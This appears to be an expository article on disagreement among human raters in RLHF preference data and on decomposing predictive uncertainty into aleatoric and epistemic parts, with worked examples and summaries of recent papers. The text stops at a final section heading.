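# Reducible and Irreducible Disagreement Among Raters in Preference Data

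## Preference labels and the problem of a split vote

Preference data record which of two answers people judge to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on such data because for many requests no automatic check can tell a good answer from a poor one. The people who make the judgements, called raters, annotators or labellers, often disagree. Some disagreements would end if the raters were corrected or given more context, while others would persist however much the raters learned. Research on prediction similarly distinguishes uncertainty that more knowledge would remove from uncertainty that would remain. Work on preference data has borrowed its terms, though how well they fit depends on why the raters disagree.

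The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. A developer first trains a general language model on human-written answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

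A preference pair consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources, and the rater preferred its answer. A response only has to be better than the other one in the pair to be preferred, so a preferred response can still be incorrect.

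### From a judgement to a training label

The rating scale affects the data that raters produce. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common designs. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in early work on Claude, has no midpoint, so a rater who finds the two answers equally good must still favor one. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater chose and which the rater rejected.

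*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority vote as the standard way to combine the answers of several raters who judge the same pair. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of more than 40,000 preference pairs, used a more elaborate procedure. It drew on over 6,400 raters, and three to five of them judged each pair independently. Raters chose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also say that neither response was valid, and if even one rater did so, the pair was removed.

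For each remaining pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, they dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. If five raters answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, for example, the three closest labels are −2, −2 and −1. These average −1.67, so the final label is −2, meaning the first response is better. The raters split three to two, but the final label shows a clear preference and no sign of the disagreement. If the three closest labels are weaker, such as −1, −1 and +1, they average −0.33, which rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues excluded pairs labeled zero from reward model training.

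They dropped the most divided pairs on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. The rule removes both kinds of pair, although a second look might settle the cases where a rater overlooked a fault, but not those that are a matter of taste. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper on an earlier dataset in the series, had already attributed some differences among raters to individual preference and some to misunderstanding of the task.

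### What a reward model does with the labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of about 0.41 for A gives 60 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

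The score combines many influences on a rater's choice. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. If 40 per cent of raters choose B, the formula can represent this split with a smaller gap between the scores, but the gap is the same whatever led them to choose it.

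### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how far raters agree is the agreement rate, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Two raters who judge 100 preference pairs and pick the same response in 70 of them have an agreement rate of 70 per cent. Part of that is luck, since two people tossing coins would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for it:

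$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement rate is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall habits but ignored the particular item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 70 per cent of pairs and each picks the first-listed response half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose instead that each picks the first-listed response in 80 pairs out of 100. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.06. On graded scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement.

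Published agreement values depend on which labels the researchers removed before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they attribute partly to the removal of outlying labels and high-disagreement pairs. The developers of HelpSteer2 reported 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after similar cleaning. Zhang and colleagues analyzed HelpSteer2's individual annotations, including those for pairs left out of the public release, and found 0.389 for preferences. The two HelpSteer2 figures are only roughly comparable, because the first measures agreement on ratings of single responses and the second measures agreement on choices between two responses. Zhang and colleagues also found 0.268 on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. A high kappa in a cleaned dataset is therefore poor evidence that the raters had similar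 judgments.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone predicting the next rater's choice can be unsure for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the process that produces the labels. For example, someone who has seen only five votes does not know what share of raters favours A. This uncertainty can be large with panels of the usual size. If 60 per cent of a population prefers A, most members of a random panel of five will still choose B about 32 per cent of the time.

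Even if the forecaster knows that the share is exactly 60 per cent, the next vote is uncertain, because the forecaster cannot tell whether the next rater belongs to the 60 per cent or the 40. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die), the uncertainty that remains when the process is fully known, given the information available for the prediction.

Textbooks usually treat epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also draw this distinction but warn that it isn't absolute, since a change of context can turn one kind into the other. For example, a forecaster who learns that the next rater always prefers short answers may be able to predict a vote that had looked random. Baan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*,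 make a related point about the guidelines given to raters. Variation among raters is usually attributed to the data and therefore called irreducible, but if the guidelines affect it, better guidelines can reduce it.

### One vote, four worlds

Suppose that a very large panel compares two responses, A and B, on a form that offers no tie. Sixty per cent of the raters choose A and 40 per cent choose B. The panel is large enough to put the luck of the draw aside, so there is almost no doubt left about the share itself. At least four different worlds could have produced it:

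1. One response contains an error that some of the raters missed.
2. The prompt was ambiguous, and raters who read it differently preferred different responses.
3. Two groups of raters have different, stable tastes.
4. Nearly everyone was close to indifferent and chose more or less at random.

An example from Zhang and colleagues fits the case of the missed error. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number whose powers produce every element of the group. One response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater without the mathematics could easily miss this. The developer should have someone check the claim and then correct the label, because the vote doesn't reliably show which label is correct. If the error is in A and only specialists can spot it, the 40 per cent are right, and a majority label would train the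 reward model to favour the faulty answer.

When raters disagree about an ambiguous prompt, there may be no error to find. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a common database program. One response introduced itself as a server and described its virtues, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the prompt, and declaring 40 per cent of the raters wrong would only hide its ambiguity. The developer should instead add the user's intention to the prompt and have the raters compare the pair again, or train the language model to ask users what they meant.

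Differences of taste can remain after any amount of clarification. Another prompt in Zhang and colleagues' collection asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. People who like brief answers and people who like thorough ones can both understand the prompt, find no mistake in either response and still prefer different ones. The developer can personalise, giving each group the kind of answer it prefers, or choose one policy for everybody and accept that some users will like it less. More raters would only make the 60 per cent estimate more precise. That figure also depends on who is recruited, and B would win if the groups made up 40 and 60 per cent of the next panel.

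Near-indifference can produce a 60/40 split, although complete indifference would give 50/50. Perhaps every rater leans very slightly towards A and would choose it six times in ten. Or perhaps 20 per cent definitely prefer A while the other 80 per cent see no difference and, with no option to record a tie, split evenly, which gives A 20 + 40 = 60 per cent. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen with two completions so close in content that such indifference would be natural. The sensible course is to let raters record a tie and to give the pair little or no weight in training. Personalisation would achieve little here, because hardly anybody cares about the difference.

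A real split vote may have more than one of these causes, and a remedy that suits one can do harm when applied to another. Treating the minority as noise does little harm when raters are nearly indifferent, but it overrides two raters in five when their tastes are settled. Personalisation works well for settled tastes, but if the vote split because some raters missed an error, it would give the faulty answer to users who resemble those raters.

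The agreement rate cannot distinguish the four worlds, because in each of them two raters drawn at random from the panel choose the same response with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot in general separate lasting differences between raters from passing randomness or hidden ties, however many votes a developer collects. To tell the four worlds apart, the developer would have to ask the raters something else or find out more about them.

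## How predictive uncertainty is split into two parts

Machine learning researchers use a standard calculation to divide the uncertainty of a model's prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, which add up to the total.

### The entropy decomposition

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If a rater chooses A with probability $p$, the entropy of the choice, in bits, is

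$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.97 bits when $p$ is 0.6, 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the choice is certain.

A model's predictions depend on its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Limited data never determines the parameters completely, so a Bayesian statistician uses a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all the parameter settings that could have produced the data. Each setting gives a probability $p_\theta$ that the next rater will choose A. The overall prediction is the average of these probabilities over the posterior, $\bar p = E[p_\theta]$, and its entropy $h(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty.

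Now suppose that someone revealed the correct setting. The forecaster would still face the entropy $h(p_\theta)$ of the vote under that setting. Nobody knows in advance which setting it will be, so the calculation takes the average, $E[h(p_\theta)]$, and this is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the rest, the amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the label $y$ and the parameters:

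$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[h(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Writing out the two entropies and subtracting one from the other gives

$$I(y;\theta) = E\left[p_\theta \log_2\frac{p_\theta}{\bar p} + (1-p_\theta)\log_2\frac{1-p_\theta}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one setting's prediction is from the average prediction. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The epistemic part therefore measures how much the plausible models' predictions differ. Disagreement among raters counts toward the aleatoric part, since a model that predicts a split among raters will give a probability near 0.5.

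There is also a version that uses variance. Record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, so that a choice with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term equals $\bar p - E[p_\theta^2]$ and the epistemic term equals $E[p_\theta^2] - \bar p^2$. Adding them cancels $E[p_\theta^2]$ and leaves the total.

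In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used mutual information to choose which items to label, and they distinguished "model uncertainty" from "observation uncertainty". In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal applied the terms aleatoric and epistemic to neural networks that interpret images. For a network that estimates the depth of each pixel, they added its predicted noise for the pixel to the variance of its depth estimates across parameter settings. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived both the entropy and the variance versions of the decomposition for Bayesian neural networks.

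### Two ensembles with the same average

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and its members can represent the plausible parameter settings. Suppose two ensembles predict the probability that a rater will prefer A to B. Both average 0.5, but every member of the united ensemble predicts 0.5, while half the members of the divided ensemble predict 0.1 and the other half predict 0.9.

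| | United ensemble | Divided ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.16 |

Every member of the divided ensemble predicts that most raters will agree, but half predict that they will choose A and half predict B. If one rater chooses A, the members that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as those that predicted 0.1, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The united ensemble's average stays at 0.5 after the same vote.

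The information gained from the vote equals the epistemic part. Before the vote, the two halves of the divided ensemble are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the parameters. After the vote, the odds are nine to one, which is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The two quantities are equal because mutual information is symmetric. Learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label by the same amount, on average, as learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters.

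For the pair on which raters split 60 to 40 per cent, every member of a good ensemble would predict 0.6 given enough votes, so the aleatoric part would be 0.97 bits and the epistemic part would be zero. These values would be the same whichever of the four causes produced the split, even if it was an error that a specialist could point out. An epistemic part of zero only means that more votes of the same kind would not change the prediction.

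### How researchers estimate the two parts

Averaging over every possible setting of a neural network's parameters is not feasible, so researchers use a sample of settings. In a deep ensemble, they train several networks separately, each with a different random starting point and order of training data. They average the entropies of the networks' predictions to get the aleatoric part, then subtract this from the entropy of the average prediction to get the epistemic part. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It runs one network many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and treats each run as a member of the ensemble. Other methods fit a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters or draw samples from the posterior with a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo, MCMC).

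The same formula gives different results depending on how the members came to differ. Depeweg and colleagues found that one setting of their approximation gave a split similar to that of a computationally intensive reference method, while lower settings did not. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, first tried sampling only the last layer of an image network. Because the epistemic estimates did not respond to unfamiliar images, Inoshita and Ueno trained five entire networks instead.

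### Choosing which items to label

The symmetry of mutual information explains why the epistemic part is of interest in active learning, where the learning system selects the items that people label next. A system that picks the items with the highest total entropy can waste labels on pairs of responses so similar that raters choose at random. The prediction for such a pair stays near 0.5 however many votes the developer buys, so the system keeps selecting it. Houlsby and colleagues proposed selecting items where the average prediction is uncertain but each individual parameter setting is confident, as in the divided ensemble. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, referring to disagreement between parameter settings.

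They also extended it to preference pairs. Their model works like the Bradley–Terry model, but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. It treats each pair as a single input with two possible labels, so the selection rule applies unchanged.

Depeweg and colleagues compared selecting data by epistemic uncertainty with selecting it by total entropy on three small artificial problems, adding data over 150 rounds and repeating each experiment five times. They scored the models by the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. On a problem where the noise varied from place to place, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. On a simulated system with abrupt jumps, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a problem where the data followed two separate curves, they were almost equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty were high in the same places.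 The advantage thus appears only where the two rules favour different items. The researchers designed the noise in all three problems, so it was much simpler than the noise in human judgment.

### Whether the estimates measure different things

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It used twelve methods that provide a distribution over predictions, including ensembles, dropout and several Bayesian approximations. For each method, it computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, eleven of the twelve methods had a correlation of at least 0.93.

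Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model has less data on them and should have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the actual spread of human labels and estimated this unavoidable correlation to be at most 0.45. They measured it for a related decomposition, so the comparison with 0.78 is not exact, but the gap is large.

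Ten people labelled the emotion in each photograph of a face in FERPlus, so uncertainty estimates can be compared directly with human disagreement. Inoshita and Ueno trained their five networks on the majority label and checked both estimates on 3,563 test images. Rater disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 with the epistemic estimate. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the aleatoric estimate tracks disagreement better, as it is meant to. But if the epistemic estimate measured only gaps in what the model had learned, it should not track disagreement almost as closely as the aleatoric estimate does.

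Inoshita and Ueno also tested whether the estimates could detect images they had altered with blur, noise and similar damage, which is supposed to be the epistemic estimate's role. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a damaged image receives a higher score than an undamaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The epistemic estimate reached 0.599 and the aleatoric estimate 0.587.

The training labels may explain the overlap. When raters split almost evenly, the majority label for a face is close to arbitrary, and so are the labels of similar faces. Separately trained networks may then give different answers, each with some confidence. They would look like the divided ensemble, even though the uncertainty comes from the raters' disagreement rather than from a lack of data. When preference data are reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, a lasting difference of taste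 could also show up as epistemic uncertainty.

Text data show how much the choice of method matters. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments each labelled by three to five raters using 28 emotion categories. They tested whether raters disagreed more on emotions with a higher average aleatoric estimate. With models trained on the shares of raters choosing each emotion, the correlation was 0.25 for dropout, 0.29 for an ensemble and 0.49 for their MCMC method. The last figure has a wide confidence interval, from 0.10 to 0.78, because it is based on only 23 emotions. They also report that selecting items by mutual information worked poorly on this dataset because some emotions are much rarer than others.

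In theory, the two parts should be somewhat entangled, because someone who is epistemically uncertain is also uncertain about the aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) quote this observation by Hüllermeier and colleagues in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots. In the divided ensemble, for example, the aleatoric part of 0.47 bits is an average of what the members predict about the raters. If the raters actually split evenly, the true value is 1 bit, and the ensemble has underestimated it by about half because its members have not yet learned how the raters split.

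### Limits that follow from the number of members

Even with perfectly trained members, a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two parts. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations are possible in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. For example, if each of five members is completely certain of one of two labels, the aleatoric part is zero, and the members can only divide five to none, four to one or three to two. The epistemic part must then be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits.

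The restriction is most severe when the members are confident. If four members give A a probability of zero and the fifth gives it 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.094 bits and the epistemic part is 0.048. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two labels, this arrangement has the smallest aleatoric part possible for five members with the same total, so their epistemic share cannot exceed about a third. Fifty members could have the same total with no aleatoric part if one gave A a probability of one and the other forty-nine gave it zero. In general, the restriction affects aleatoric values up to $1/N$ bits for an ensemble of $N$ members. The proof of the exact boundary covers only two labels, which is enough for a choice between two responses.

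Christensen and colleagues connect this to epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic part shrinks as networks grow. They trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell with network size, to about 20 per cent in the largest networks, and rose when they added members to the ensemble. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and for confident predictions a small ensemble must have more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty. The researchers do not claim that this is the only cause. Still, a low epistemic share in a large model is weak evidence that the model has little left to learn, particularly if the ensemble is small.

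### Disputed definitions and proposed alternatives

Researchers disagree about what the epistemic part should measure, so better estimation would not end the debate. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a learner that has narrowed the probability of a label down to two possibilities, 0 and 1. For a preference pair, this means being sure that all raters will agree without knowing which response they will choose. The mutual information for this belief is 1 bit, the highest possible value. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as the number of models the learner still considers possible would call the uncertainty almost minimal, because only two remain. They would assign the maximum to a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, even though its mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

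In this example, mutual information makes sense as a measure of how much a learner can expect to learn from the next vote. The learner with two possibilities needs only one vote to know which is correct. The learner with a flat belief gains little from one vote and would need many to find the share. The measure is therefore better suited to choosing the next item to label than to describing how much a model has yet to learn.

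Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, prefer the variance version, which they describe as free of the formal defects that critics have found in mutual information. But it does not resolve this dispute, because the variance of $p_\theta$ is 0.25 for the two-possibility belief and 0.083 for the flat one, the same order as under mutual information.

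Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the competing measures come from different choices of loss function, which is used to score predictions. Logarithmic loss leads to the entropy version and squared error to the variance version. Their derivation also produces a third term, bias, which measures the distance between the average prediction and the truth. If all members of the ensemble predict 0.5 but 90 per cent of raters would choose A, the bias is 0.74 bits and the epistemic part is still zero. Calculating the bias requires the true share of raters who would choose A, which the ensemble's predictions alone do not provide.

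Other proposals change how the two parts are estimated. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a separate method for each. When they paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a score for how far an image lies from the training data, the correlation between the two was only 0.15. The distance score was also unrelated to rater disagreement, as an epistemic estimate should be. It detected damaged images best, but they had tuned it on the same kind and degree of damage, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was more severe.

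Training an ensemble of large language models often takes too much compute, so Grünefeld and colleagues estimate the epistemic part from a single model. They calculate how sensitive the predicted probability is to small changes in the parameters, assuming that all parameters are equally uncertain. The aleatoric part is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability. On artificial classification problems with two labels, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and an MCMC reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. When used to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, the combined estimate reached an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with conflicting plausible answers, but was near chance on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

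Kirchhof and colleagues would go further and drop the division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty for chatbots, because a chatbot can reduce the seemingly irreducible uncertainty in a vague request by asking the user what they meant. They accept that estimating the two separately has been useful in more structured tasks such as classification, and predicting a rater's choice between two fixed responses is such a task.

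### The case for an imperfect split

Defenders of the division reply that the two estimates need not be independent to be useful. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) consider the distinction sound and attribute the problems to current mathematical tools. Inoshita and Ueno argue that the distinction is useful in practice because an ambiguous face and a badly damaged image can both produce low confidence but call for different responses. Their system rejects an image if the epistemic estimate is high, reports that the expression is ambiguous if only the aleatoric estimate is high, and otherwise gives the most likely emotion.

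The epistemic estimate was compared with a single confidence score, with both set to reject 70 per cent of the damaged images. The epistemic estimate kept 18.0 per cent of the ambiguous but undamaged faces, and the single score kept 9.8 per cent. Rejecting 70 per cent of all images at random would have kept 30 per cent. The epistemic estimate was thus more likely to reject an ambiguous face than a damaged one, which the split was meant to prevent.

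The results on two smaller groups of images are better. For 176 images that showed no face, the average epistemic estimate rose from 0.104 to 0.232, and the estimate distinguished them from ordinary faces with an AUROC of 0.754. For 81 faces that the raters had marked "unknown", the average aleatoric estimate rose from 0.245 to 0.555. The split seems to work best when an input is very different from the training data or is clearly ambiguous.

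How accurate the split needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A developer who uses the epistemic estimate to choose which preference pairs to send to more raters needs only a roughly correct ranking, and a bad choice wastes a few labels. Using a high aleatoric estimate as a reason to leave a pair alone is riskier, because an undetected error can also produce a high estimate.

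## Why reducibility depends on what data can be collected

A missed error counts towards the aleatoric part if the developer can only collect more votes, even though a specialist might resolve it at once. Cases like this have led several researchers to argue that whether uncertainty is reducible always depends on the model someone uses to describe the problem and on the data they can collect.

### Reducible within a model

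The argument comes from engineering. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on models of risk and reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. For example, the strength of a steel beam would be epistemic for an engineer who can test the beam, and aleatory for one who has only the average and spread for beams of that type. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the labels useful, because engineers can use them to identify which uncertainties are worth working on. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven competing accounts of the two terms, including this one, in which practitioners use the terms to tell one another which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

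Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as all other uncertainty. If nobody records anything about the roll of a fair die, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If somebody measured the die's starting position and every rotation, the result would be predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. A determinist could argue that enough measurement would make any event predictable, so Gruber and colleagues fix the inputs and the model before they classify the uncertainty.

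Reducibility depends on the choice of model as well as the choice of inputs. Suppose raters like answers of medium length, but a reward model can only represent a steady preference for longer or for shorter ones. It will make errors however many votes the developer collects. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains with the best model of the chosen type, so they would count these errors as aleatoric. Others would not, because a more flexible model would remove the errors.

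In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan and colleagues argue that the usual terms cause trouble by conflating two questions: whether uncertainty comes from the data or the model, and whether anyone can reduce it. Their example of rater guidelines showed that uncertainty from the data can be reducible. A developer who trains one reward model and treats its parameters as correct cannot work to reduce uncertainty from the model, because they have no representation of parameter uncertainty. Baan and colleagues therefore put source and reducibility on separate axes, and a practitioner can change how reducible a source of uncertainty is by changing the data collection or the model.

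Even with the two questions separated, the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may not cover everything researchers want to describe. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that they want to describe how uncertain a prediction is, how that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how spread out the data are.

### A hidden bit

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turned the argument into a proof by constructing a very small prediction problem:

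1. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, $J$, which is 0 or 1.
2. All the training data come from one place, $X=0$. Each label there is a fresh coin toss that has nothing to do with $J$.
3. The forecaster has to predict a label at another place, $X=1$, where the label always equals $J$.

The forecaster's uncertainty about the label at $X=1$ stays at 1 bit even after a million training examples. Someone who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part, for which the standard measure is the mutual information between the label and $J$, is the whole bit. But a single label from $X=1$ would reveal $J$ and remove the uncertainty.

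The missed error in the 60/40 example can have the same structure. Suppose the developer knows that one of the two responses contains an error and thinks A and B are equally likely to be the faulty one. The error could be in B, with enough raters noticing it to give A its majority, or it could be in A but so technical that most raters missed it and chose A for its clearer style. If the panel would split 60 to 40 in either case, neither its votes nor ten thousand more from the same pool would help identify the faulty response, but a reliable specialist could identify it with one answer.

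Young uses the construction to show that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both the standard measure and a common definition of epistemic uncertainty. By the standard measure, the whole bit is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. But the definition limits epistemic uncertainty to the part that vanishes with more training data. The bit never vanishes, so under this definition it has to be aleatoric.

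Young's solution is to divide uncertainty into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even for someone who knows $J$.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source.

To calculate the two epistemic parts, let $U_n$ be the epistemic uncertainty after $n$ training examples. Let $U_{\text{same}}$ be the lowest level that any amount of further data from the same source can reach, and let $U_{\text{wider}}$ be the lowest level that a wider set of collection methods can reach. Then

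$$U_n - U_{\text{wider}} = \underbrace{(U_n - U_{\text{same}})}_{\text{sample-reducible}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{same}} - U_{\text{wider}})}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}}$$

For the hidden bit, the sample-reducible part is zero, and the mechanism-reducible part is 1 bit if the wider set includes a label from $X=1$. If the developer has no access to specialists and no other way to check the responses, $U_{\text{wider}}$ equals $U_{\text{same}}$ and the mechanism-reducible part is also zero, even though the answer is no more random than before.

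Young also covers the case where specialists make mistakes, so labels at $X=1$ match $J$ only most of the time. If specialists are right nine times in ten, the uncertainty about a specialist's answer is 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic, the same values as in the divided ensemble. More votes from the ordinary panel do not reduce the epistemic part. One specialist's answer reduces it to 0.21 bits on average, and a second, independent answer reduces it to 0.12. The aleatoric part stays at 0.47 bits however many specialists answer, because the next one could still be mistaken.

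The complete separation between the two places is an extreme case. Young shows that if even a small share of the training data comes from $X=1$, enough data will eventually remove the epistemic part. But the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to that share. For example, if one label in a thousand came from an identified specialist, a batch of 780 labels would have a 46 per cent chance of containing no specialist labels. For a developer with a limited budget, such a small overlap is not much better than none.

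An ensemble may not show that the developer needs a different source of data. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with 10 per cent noise, where the true epistemic part was 0.53 bits throughout. The estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The training data contain no information about $J$, so the best available prediction is 0.5, and all the networks learned to make it. They came to resemble the united ensemble, whose uncertainty appears to be entirely aleatoric. This result applies when training leads every network to the same best prediction. For linear models that can fit their data in many ways, Young proves that the disagreement depends on how widely the starting values vary, which the developer chooses.

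### The reply that "reducible" meant reducible by some data

Young anticipates the objection that most researchers would say epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle by some data, not necessarily more of the same kind. On this view, the specialist's answer is a legitimate way to reduce the uncertainty, so the hidden bit is epistemic under both the measure and the definition, and the contradiction disappears. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means, giving the example of two overlapping classes that become separable when the learner receives a second feature.

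Young accepts that the definition and the measure agree if there is no limit on the data. But then anyone who claims that some uncertainty is reducible has to specify which data would reduce it, which the three-way division was meant to make explicit. Young also argues that researchers who would accept the broad meaning often work with the narrow one. Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Active-learning systems respond to a high epistemic estimate by sampling more of the same kind of data. Researchers validate an estimator by showing that its values fall as the dataset grows, and one widely used estimator has this fall built into its formula.

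The reply is a good defence of the word, and Young credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Baan and colleagues, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman with versions of the point that reducibility is relative. The paper contributes a case in which the usual practice would waste the entire labelling budget. How closely preference data resemble that case is an empirical question. A panel with a few capable raters would probably split somewhat differently when the error is in A than when it is in B. A large number of votes could then reveal the difference, provided the developer knew what split to expect in each case.

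### More votes or more information about the voters

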